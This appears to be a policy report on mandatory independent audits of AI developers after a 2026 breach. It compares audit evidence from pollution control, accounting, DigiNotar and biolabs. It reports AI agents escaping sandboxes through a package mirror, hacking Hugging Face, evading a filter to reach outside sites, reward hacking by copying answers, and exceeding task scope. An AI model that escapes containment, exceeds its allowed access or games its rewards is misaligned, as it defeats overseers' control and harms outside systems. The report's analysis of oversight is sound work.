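Other proposals would have the government do the testing. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, would review a covered model before its developer first releases it or deploys a substantially modified version. The NSA would get the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. It would look for abilities that could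 enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more. The company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, which gives the findings more force than an IVO's. If the government missed its deadline, though, the company could deploy anyway. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. He has a point about classified threats, and unlike a private tester, a government agency doesn't risk losing business over its findings.

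The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also calls for government testing before release.

Testing before release would have come too late to prevent OpenAI's breach, if it happened at all. The experimental model wasn't being prepared for release, so no review would have begun. GPT-5.6 Sol was, but a test of its hacking ability would have confirmed what OpenAI was already measuring without examining the network the model ran on. The test would also have put a capable hacking agent on another network, and UK AISI's experience in July suggests that a government body can misjudge that risk too.

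President Trump's executive order of June 2 applies the same idea but makes participation voluntary. It directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

### Who can stop a model

Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. It does not require an audit of whether a company's shutdown process works. OpenAI's incomplete shutdown in July is a good reason to have an outsider test that process.

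The bill's definition would probably exclude the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began inside a structured test and mostly involved a model OpenAI had not released.

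Anthropic's draft bill combines registered evaluators with incident reports due within 72 hours, and would require a court order to block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. Requiring a court order helps protect a company from a Secretary who wants to punish it for other reasons. But a judge would need evidence, and in the first week of July the useful evidence was in OpenAI's logs. Both bills depend on an auditor or an incident report to get that evidence out of the company.

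OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September, even though its own breach had given it the most recent reason of any company to fear them. Its request still leaves much room for disagreement over who tests, how much access they get and what happens after the tests.

Meanwhile, several companies have accepted an external auditor without a law requiring it. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An audit of internal controls could include the firewall around a research network, and a board committee is a sensible place to report a problem that junior staff have tolerated. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. If a company refused to let the auditor run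 commands on a package mirror, the auditor could do little except resign or complain.

### A rule about the sandbox itself

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has proposed requiring sandboxing for high-risk tests and funding independent investigations.

A package mirror illustrates the difference from the FRONTIER Act. If the law requires an audit, the company hires a reviewer, who might not look at the mirror and who needs a standard before calling it a fault. A law that requires sandboxing sets that standard from the first day, and an engineer who wants to connect a test network to the internet has to explain why that is legal.

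A sandboxing rule could also cover organizations that audit bills miss. If it applied to anyone who runs a high-risk test, it would bind Irregular as well as its customers. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether to forbid tests like UK AISI's, which deliberately gave agents internet access, or set conditions for them.

The rule alone would not have been enough, however. OpenAI and Irregular both believed their environments were isolated, so they would have reported in good faith that they complied. A sandbox requirement only works if somebody tries to escape the sandbox and the wording covers the services around it. OpenAI's design would have satisfied a rule to "run dangerous tests in a sandbox", but not a rule that "no machine that a test agent can reach, directly or through another service, may connect to the internet during the test".

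King prefers IVOs because technical rules in a statute can become obsolete or turn into a box-ticking exercise. But that objection applies mainly to rules about particular products and settings. A test of whether an agent can send a message to the outside world concerns a result, and it should still make sense when nobody uses package mirrors any more. Congress could state the required result in the law, leave the methods to the Under Secretary, and have IVOs check that the result is achieved.

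METR and Redwood relied on OpenAI for the model access they needed to investigate it. EFF's proposal to fund investigations would make investigators less dependent on the company, but they would still need a legal right of access.

The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is a less formal effort. It has more than two dozen members from both parties and plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress, Lau and colleagues report. It would draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community, who can pass on news quickly but can't compel a company to hand over its firewall rules.

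## Studies of audits and inspections in other industries

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest AI developers would choose and pay the IVOs that judge them. Private auditors in other industries work on much the same terms. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, write that in every market they know of, the audited company hires its own auditor. AI audits are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, so the best evidence on such arrangements comes from factories, accountants, a Dutch internet company and laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

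### False pollution readings in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must hire a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution. The auditor visits three times and reports to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

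Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants. For two years, these plants had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges, which never competed for these audits, re-measured a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

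The researchers also sent the colleges to some of those other plants to find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 percent of the plants as within the legal limit, most of them just within it. The colleges found that 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

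The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants under the reformed system, so the improvement didn't come from better firms joining the scheme.

Pollution at the reformed plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the readings vary. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit is 30. But a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and the effect shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was also most likely to shut down or cut off from electricity.

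The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show which mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise that change separately. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor can collect a higher fee and do no extra work, and re-checks are a weak threat if a reputation for leniency still brings in clients. The researchers also raised the money for the fund themselves, so the trial doesn't show whether plants would accept a levy. Two years may also be too short for auditors and re-checkers to start colluding.

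The lesson about pay applies fairly directly to AI, since a fee that covers only interviews won't pay for a connection test. But the Gujarat reforms mainly made auditors report what they could easily have measured. At OpenAI and Irregular, an honest, well-paid auditor who used a poor method could have shared the companies' mistaken belief.

Re-checking is harder to transfer to AI security testing. A college can re-test the same chimney ten days later and expect roughly the same emissions. Irregular's test environments change so quickly that a second auditor might find a different one, or none. If the two auditors disagreed, the company could say that the firewall had changed between visits. The second auditor would need a saved copy of the configuration or would have to come on the same day.

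There are few AI developers to audit. Suppose an IVO has two clients and reports on each twice a year. If each report has a 20 percent chance of being re-checked, a careless IVO has a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) of getting through the year without a re-check. But with so few reports, a government could afford to re-check them all.

### Inspecting the accountants

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added inspections to US financial regulation by putting the auditors of public companies under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that decides who can perform audits, conducts investigations and sets fines. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator supported making companies change auditors periodically, but the reform didn't go through.

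The effect of these inspections is hard to measure within the United States because they apply to every auditor of a public company. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) uses auditors in other countries instead. Many foreign companies registered with the US regulator use auditors in their own countries. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect those auditors too, but some governments forbid it. This allows a comparison between auditors who know they may be inspected and auditors doing similar work who know they won't be.

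Lamoreaux found that audit quality was higher in countries where the PCAOB could inspect auditors, whether or not the country had its own audit regulator. The American inspections therefore seem to have added something to local oversight.

This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trial. The bans on inspectors were not assigned at random, so governments that keep inspectors out may differ from the others in ways that also affect audits. Audit quality is also hard to observe. The study looks at matters such as going-concern warnings, in which an auditor doubts that a company can stay in business, and weaknesses in internal controls. Auditors who expect an inspection might issue more warnings because their work is better or just because they are more cautious, and nobody can check which by repeating a measurement, as colleges did with chimneys in Gujarat.

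Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality for non-US-listed foreign clients?*, studied companies in 55 countries that used PCAOB-registered auditors but had no US listing. They found that an auditor's first inspection improved the audits of these companies, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection. This suggests that inspecting auditors does more than just having the power to inspect them, and that the benefit can spread to clients the inspections weren't meant to protect.

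Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compare US companies that PCAOB inspections began to affect at different times, which avoids the need to compare countries. But they study how strongly markets respond to unexpected earnings, which measures investors' trust in the accounts rather than the accounts' accuracy. Public trust in AI audits could similarly rise without any test network becoming safer.

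The nearest parallel in AI is a government office that inspects IVOs. Such an office would have an advantage over the re-checkers in Gujarat because it could examine the auditor's file long after the test environment was gone. The file would need to include the firewall rules the auditor saw and the raw results of any connection tests.

Accounting also has detailed auditing standards, while containment auditing has hardly any. An inspector could therefore confirm only that an IVO had followed its own approved plan.

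### DigiNotar's secure network

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that issues the digital certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2008) audited it against WebTrust, a set of criteria for such companies, and DigiNotar was also certified against European standards. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates. Someone then used one of them, for Google's websites, to intercept users' traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar was bankrupt by late September.

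*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of an investigation by the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, describes a network with 24 internal segments. The servers that issued certificates were in a segment called Secure-net, in a room behind a hand scanner, a PIN code and a double set of doors. No one could reach Secure-net directly from the internet, and the general layout of the zones followed best practice.

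The separation between the segments failed. DigiNotar didn't strictly define or enforce the zones, and many of its firewall's 156 rules made exceptions for traffic between segments. The intruder got into the public web servers on June 17, then into the office network, and from there into Secure-net by July 1. Fox-IT found that the intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed certificates.

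OpenAI's package mirror let agents out through a connected machine, the same kind of weakness that let an intruder in through DigiNotar's office network.

Weaknesses in other controls made the damage worse. SANS's *Updated DigiNotar SSL Incident Response Report*, which summarises Fox-IT's interim findings, says that one username and password could open all the certificate servers. DigiNotar also kept most logs on the same servers whose activity they recorded, and the intruder tampered with those logs. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore couldn't treat a log without suspicious entries as evidence that nothing had happened.

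Fox-IT investigated the break-in, not the auditors, so any explanation of why certification missed the problem is partly guesswork. Timing may be part of the reason. The auditors warned in their 2008 report that later changes to DigiNotar's systems or controls could invalidate its conclusions, and the break-in came two and a half years later.

The audit method is probably another part of the explanation. An auditor who looked at the network diagram would have seen a sensible design, and the locked room would have been even more reassuring. Finding the weakness required trying to reach Secure-net from an ordinary office machine, or going through the firewall's exceptions one by one. Fox-IT recommends running regular penetration tests, not always with the same team, and physically separating vital systems from untrusted networks as far as possible.

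Even a good investigation can leave a firewall's exact rules unexamined. Hoogstraaten and colleagues relied on interviews with DigiNotar's administrators to describe how its firewall normally worked, and they list the exact rules among the things they did not examine. By the time they investigated, the Dutch government mainly wanted to know how far the damage had spread and who was responsible.

DigiNotar also received an outside review between the break-in and the public scandal. It consulted a security firm on July 25, and two days later the firm delivered a report identifying one compromised web server and one compromised certificate server, which were a small part of the problem. By the end of July, DigiNotar believed it had contained the incident. The false Google certificate was still valid, and DigiNotar revoked it only on August 29, after a user in Iran had posted a browser warning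 online.

The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* examined how the government protects its digital communication with citizens. The board concluded that the government had relied too much on trust and too little on regular audits. More audits would help only if they tested the boundaries that earlier auditors had apparently assumed were secure.

Some of the DigiNotar case doesn't carry over to AI. A certificate authority does one main job, so it can keep its critical servers in a small network that rarely changes, while a research network has to run many kinds of jobs. DigiNotar also had to keep an outsider out, whereas an AI agent under test starts inside with permission to run commands. A tester at an AI company should therefore work outward from the sandbox instead of inward from the internet.

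### Laboratories that handle dangerous germs

High-containment laboratories have more in common with AI sandboxes, because they keep something dangerous in order to study it. The Federal Select Agent Program oversees US laboratories that work with certain hazardous germs and toxins. The health and agriculture departments run it together, according to the Government Accountability Office's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017). The Scientist's *Report Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens* puts the number of laboratories at 276.

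The programme checks laboratories against federal rules on the use and transfer of these materials, and a laboratory can meet those rules without being especially secure. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared physical perimeter security at five laboratories of the highest containment level. Two had markedly fewer of the controls it looked for, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had approved both. The other three had all or nearly all of the controls because the agencies that owned or controlled them had imposed requirements beyond the programme's own regulations.

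Serious lapses also went on for years. GAO told Congress that in 2015 the Department of Defense discovered that one of its laboratories had accidentally sent live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. In 2014, government staff had found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room. Security Management's *Containment Strategies* (2018) describes a private laboratory that had repeatedly sent a potentially lethal form of the poison ricin to a federal training centre since 2011, which the Department of Homeland Security discovered only in late 2016.

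More frequent inspections would not necessarily have stopped the anthrax shipments. The laboratory presumably thought the bacteria were dead, much as OpenAI thought its test machines were isolated. An inspector who accepted the laboratory's belief could have made the same mistake at each of about 12 annual inspections. Trying to grow bacteria from a few outgoing packages would have been a better check, provided the method could detect any survivors.

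GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) examined inactivation, which makes a germ harmless but still useful for research. GAO could not establish how often inactivation had failed between 2003 and 2015, partly because the programme's reporting forms didn't require laboratories to identify such incidents. The Illinois AI law's narrow definition of a reportable incident leaves a similar gap in reporting.

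GAO also doubted that the inspectors were independent enough. Its 2017 review made 11 recommendations and found that the programme let some agencies oversee their own laboratories, which could create conflicts of interest. In 2014, GAO had already described laboratory oversight as fragmented and self-policing, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

This suggests that using a government inspector may not solve the problem of who pays. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the official who licenses IVOs under the FRONTIER Act would be too. If that official also had to check CAISI's test networks, the department would be overseeing itself. UK AISI's request for an outside review by METR avoids this, though METR's own independence has limits.

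In a separate review of federal departments, GAO found that inspection results did not routinely reach the senior officials who could act on them. Without such reports, GAO explained in a passage quoted by HSToday, officials have trouble recognising when apparently isolated lapses point to "systemic weaknesses". GAO made 33 recommendations, and two departments replied that some of them needed no further action. Similarly, OpenAI's leaders did not know on July 5 about the message board their staff had seen.

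The laboratory and DigiNotar cases have a selection bias that the Gujarat trial avoids. People investigated them because something had gone wrong, and an inspection that prevents an accident rarely gets a report. These cases can show how a check fails, but not how many failures the checks prevented, so the anthrax shipments don't show that laboratory inspection is useless.

Germs also differ from AI agents, which can read the reporting rules and trade stolen passwords with each other. A germ's physical container may stay the same for years, so an inspector can return to it, but an AI agent's environment may exist for only a few days, and the agent can try many routes out of it in that time.

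### Who pays, who re-checks and whether the audit tests the real system

Testing the real system matters most for failures like those of 2026. Independent pay and re-checks mainly discourage auditors from lying or cutting corners, and an honest mistake can go unnoticed despite both. If legislators can agree on only one requirement, they should therefore make auditors attempt a connection from the actual test environment, including from its shared services.

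How auditors are paid still affects whether they do that work well. Even if regulations under the FRONTIER Act barred fees that depend on the result, a company could choose not to rehire a strict IVO. Under the Gujarat model, developers would pay into a common fund and an official would assign the auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as auditors of AI companies would.

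Random assignment would be harder for AI audits, though, because only a few organisations have examined an AI developer from the inside, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputation, but given recent American history, they don't think this is enough without regulatory oversight. With so few auditors, assigning them from outside would do less to protect their independence, so re-checks would matter more.

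The re-checker shouldn't compete for the same clients, just as the colleges in Gujarat didn't. It would also need a way to deal with environments that change every day. One way, from theoretical work by Rahman that Duflo and colleagues cite, is to change something at random and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues didn't need to do this in Gujarat, because pollution varies by itself and the colleges could measure it again.

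An AI regulator could open a route to the internet in a copy of a test environment and give the copy to the IVO without saying what had changed. The regulator would know in advance what the IVO should find and wouldn't have to return before the settings changed. But the developer would have to help build a realistic copy without warning the IVO, and nobody should run a hacking agent in the copy.

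## Whether mandatory audits would change what AI developers do

When auditors in Gujarat began reporting honestly, pollution fell mainly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. An AI audit law would also have to give companies a reason to act on what auditors find. The argument that it would has two premises. Auditors learn things that managers don't know or haven't acted on, and having to report a finding to someone outside the company makes waiting riskier. If both are true, companies will fix problems earlier than they otherwise would.

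OpenAI's staff had seen agents misusing the package mirror well before July and let the work continue, which is the hardest fact to reconcile with this argument.

### The decision to continue on June 27

The people who answered the June 27 alert already knew that agents were using the mirror to move through the network, so an auditor could have told them very little. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did. The company conceded only that it could have responded earlier, and an earlier response might have been as narrow as the one on July 5.

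Whether a duty to tell somebody outside would have changed the decision depends on what sets off the duty. Suppose that stopping a run costs a company *C* in lost work. Continuing carries a chance *p* of harm that would cost it *L*. If continuing after a reportable event also adds an expected cost *R*, through fines or a damaging record, the company saves money by stopping when

*C* < *pL* + *R*

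In a hypothetical case, stopping would cost $1 million and the harm would cost $100 million. Staff who put the chance of harm at one in a thousand would expect continuing to cost $100,000, so they would continue. If continuing also carried $1 million in expected penalties, its expected cost would rise to $1.1 million and they would stop, even though their estimate of the danger hadn't changed. A reporting duty can therefore change what staff do even when they are wrong about the risk.

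But *R* is zero if staff decide that nothing reportable has happened. Under the Illinois definition, they would have had to recognise both deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the optimism that led them to continue would also have led them to conclude that they had nothing to report. A factual trigger, such as an agent reaching an unapproved internet address, leaves less room for optimistic judgement and would have applied to what staff saw in late May.

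A legal duty would probably have made OpenAI write a procedure for sending alerts like the one in the ExploitGym run to lawyers and senior managers by a deadline. It is unlikely that on-call engineers would have weighed the company's penalties when the alert came in. The run went on for a week after the alert, so even a slow procedure could have reached someone before it ended. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which the company says oversaw the review after the breach, might well have paused the run. It's much less clear that any member would have asked why the mirror had an internet connection, and unless someone did, a pause would only have postponed the escape.

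OpenAI's managers also apparently didn't know about some problems in training. Axios reports that the company's investigation found a training run in which agents increasingly exploited their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken. Models sometimes received rewards after using such methods. One agent obtained the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and earned the reward for completing the task. An auditor with access to training records could have told managers about this months earlier.

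### Pauses without a legal duty

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models meant for deployment. It delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. It later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also mentions that decision. Anthropic kept outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models on hold after July and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

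No audit law forced these decisions, and they slowed the companies in a race for customers. They count against the view that developers act only under compulsion. Still, all of them came after the Hugging Face breach had become public. In TechRadar's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, the chief technology officer of Advania UK, an IT services company, argues that developers made the summer's disclosures on their own timetable and according to their incentives, with one admission putting pressure on the next company. That description doesn't fit the first disclosure, which Hugging Face published before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, though it fits the later ones better. OpenAI then claimed responsibility one day after finding the evidence, by the dates in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

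Developers had made easy repairs quickly before July too. OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within a business day. But it removed the package mirror, which many research jobs relied on, only after agents had used it to attack another company. The third premise is therefore weakest for repairs that are disruptive and seem unnecessary. A law would change what developers do most for these repairs, if it set a deadline for them.

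### From the September pledges to the contracts

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge, and OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence".

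Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as of October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole texts. Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions, including protection from retaliation, in a letter that more than 200 researchers signed.

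By October 15, Anthropic had given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Anthropic's other evaluators start on weaker terms. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

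By December the two companies had announced these assignments:

| Company | Evaluator | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing, among other work |
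| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second test of its monitors, agreed only in outline |
| OpenAI | Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training |

None of these descriptions includes checking what a test machine can reach. METR's study of OpenAI's largest training run comes closest, because it covers failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed, which would include a sandbox escape. Goodfire's work looks more like consulting, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

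OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and, as thezvi points out, doesn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. This gives the Trump administration's approach some support, because signed contracts followed within seven weeks of a voluntary accord with no penalties. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and doesn't want to impede an industry that is driving economic growth.

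### A reviewer disagrees in public

METR's first reports from inside Anthropic are an early test of whether outside findings put pressure on a company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

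METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would give other developers a "roadmap" and worsen the risk METR was worried about. He also promised new safety steps and a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

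Anthropic therefore responded within a day, but no one can compel it to deliver the report or the steps.

The redactions also suggest that better publication rights may not mean more openness. Under older terms, Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), yet it cut nothing. Those reviewers had seen only the internal risk report, while the METR team had much deeper access and saw more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

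### What voluntary action left undone

On August 26, OpenAI set out its plans for preventing a repeat of the breach. On September 20, a filter meant to stop an agent in a training run from reaching outside sites failed, and the agent queried a chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped the run. By September 25, it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

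This response was far stricter than the one on June 27, so OpenAI had evidently learned something without a law requiring it to. But the agreement with METR and Redwood had excluded the planned repairs from their investigation, which left the company to judge its own progress. An outside connection test before training restarted could have found the gap if it had covered that filter.

Disclosure was also patchy. An AI agent gained access to a Medicare portal on June 18, and the public learned of it late. ITPro describes a "wave of admissions" after the Hugging Face breach that included the hacking of an Australian government website. If a 72-hour reporting duty had been in force and someone had noticed the Medicare access that day, a report would have been due on June 21. Officials would then have known that agents were reaching outside systems, 20 days before the first secrets left Hugging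 Face.

Before the sandbox failures, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The change came in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change isn't obviously cynical, since a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead, and Anthropic did pause some of its work in the summer.

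The change does show a weakness in any audit that only checks a company against its own framework, because the company can rewrite an inconvenient promise before the auditor arrives and then pass. A standard that binds every developer also weakens the excuse of competitive pressure, at least among companies the law covers.

Civil-society groups want such a standard. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 20 organisations asked for safety rules set by the government rather than by companies, for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently", and for states to keep the right to set stricter rules. OpenAI accepts part of this. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, though the company hasn't endorsed the whole bill. CBS News reported that OpenAI had never before supported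 a federal mandate for outside assessment.

### False assurance and the checklist

Sceptics doubt that anyone knows how to audit AI models. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to conclude much from test results about settings that weren't tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from a single model to many interacting agents adds so many sources of variation that "it's a mess". When the public and a company's managers hear that a model was "independently audited", they may relax when they shouldn't.

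This is a good reason to distrust an audit opinion that a model is safe, but a weaker reason to distrust a narrow opinion about what a machine can reach. People may mistake the narrow opinion for the broad one, so the auditor's public summary would have to state what the audit left out.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In his experience, auditors of large environments find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He is right about auditors who look wherever is convenient, but auditors who choose test environments at random from a complete list can at least calculate how much they might have missed.

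A company can also prepare only for the tests it expects. If every audit tries the same connection from the same kind of sandbox, engineers will make sure that test passes and may neglect neighboring services. Auditors can counter this by keeping some tests unannounced, but that won't help if they are afraid of losing the client. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

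### Trade secrets and stolen keys

Developers have some reason to fear leaks. An evaluator who has seen one company's training methods would be valuable to its rivals. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time. But an auditor can see secrets without publishing them. An official could compare the unredacted report with the public one, so that the company isn't the only judge of its redactions.

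The objection is also weaker for containment than for McCandlish's research data. Firewall rules reveal something about how a company organises its computers but very little about how it trains better models. In July an OpenAI engineer gave a public talk on sandbox design.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank, warned in a 2026 report that every new access route for outside evaluators also gives thieves, spies and saboteurs a way in. Bug's *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora*, an article in a Croatian technology magazine, summarises the findings. RUSI found that standards for secure access are inconsistent. Some evaluators get a limited connection to a model, while others can see its internals or training systems. RUSI proposes a matrix that sets each type of access against each type of threat. The largest risks it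 identifies include stolen or carelessly handled credentials, slow withdrawal of access and users with too many privileges.

Evaluators are targets for theft. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key it used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, others probed its systems and tried to get internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it calls both incidents near-misses and has increased its spending on security.

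OpenAI's mirror had some of the same weaknesses. For both auditors and agents, the remedy is to issue credentials that each open one system and expire when the work ends. A containment auditor can also do most of the work without holding a copy of the model, which would be the most valuable thing to steal. RUSI's warning applies more strongly to sending models with reduced safeguards to many outside laboratories than to containment audits.

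### Too few auditors, and the cost of waiting

The proposed ban on working at two developers at once would worsen the shortage of experienced evaluators. Money is also short. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in the CNBC report who would pay evaluators and what business model could support them.

The severity of the shortage depends on what the audit covers. Suppose each of the six companies that signed the White House accord had two containment audits a year, each taking four people three weeks. That is 144 person-weeks, or about three full-time jobs. Even if preparation and reports tripled the figure, nine or ten people could do the work, and many of them could be ordinary network testers rather than specialists in AI behaviour. Krell's objection applies to the much larger job of judging a whole company. If a law required that larger job immediately,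 unqualified people would probably end up doing it.

Delay is a more serious problem if a company must wait for approval before it can train or release anything. Some defensive uses of AI would arrive later, and a developer might run fewer safety tests if each one needed an auditor's signature. A periodic inspection needn't stop work. The delay from audits should also be weighed against the summer's pauses. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, compared with three weeks for the audit in the example. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, argues in Global Security Mag that a model going rogue is itself a business risk.

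### Reports, lawsuits and the power to stop a test

Whether an audit or a reporting duty would have helped more depends on whether anyone involved already knew about the problem. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew that the test environments were online, so for months there was nothing to report, and someone had to test the connection to find the problem. At OpenAI, staff had known of unapproved internet access since May. A report based on a simple factual trigger would have been faster and cheaper than an audit there, and it wouldn't have depended on when an auditor visited.

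Lawsuits come later still, but they can force a company to hand over documents that a voluntary reviewer never sees. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and other states asked the company to preserve its records. California sued OpenAI in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims that the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these claims.

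The prospect of paying damages should encourage companies to take care beforehand. But a company weighs the possible loss by its probability (*pL*), so the prospect has little effect on staff who think the chance of harm is close to zero. An audit can strengthen the incentive, because a company that ignored a written warning about its mirror would have trouble telling a court that nobody could have foreseen the attack. For the same reason, the company's lawyers may prefer that auditors report the most serious findings orally, so a law would have to require written findings.

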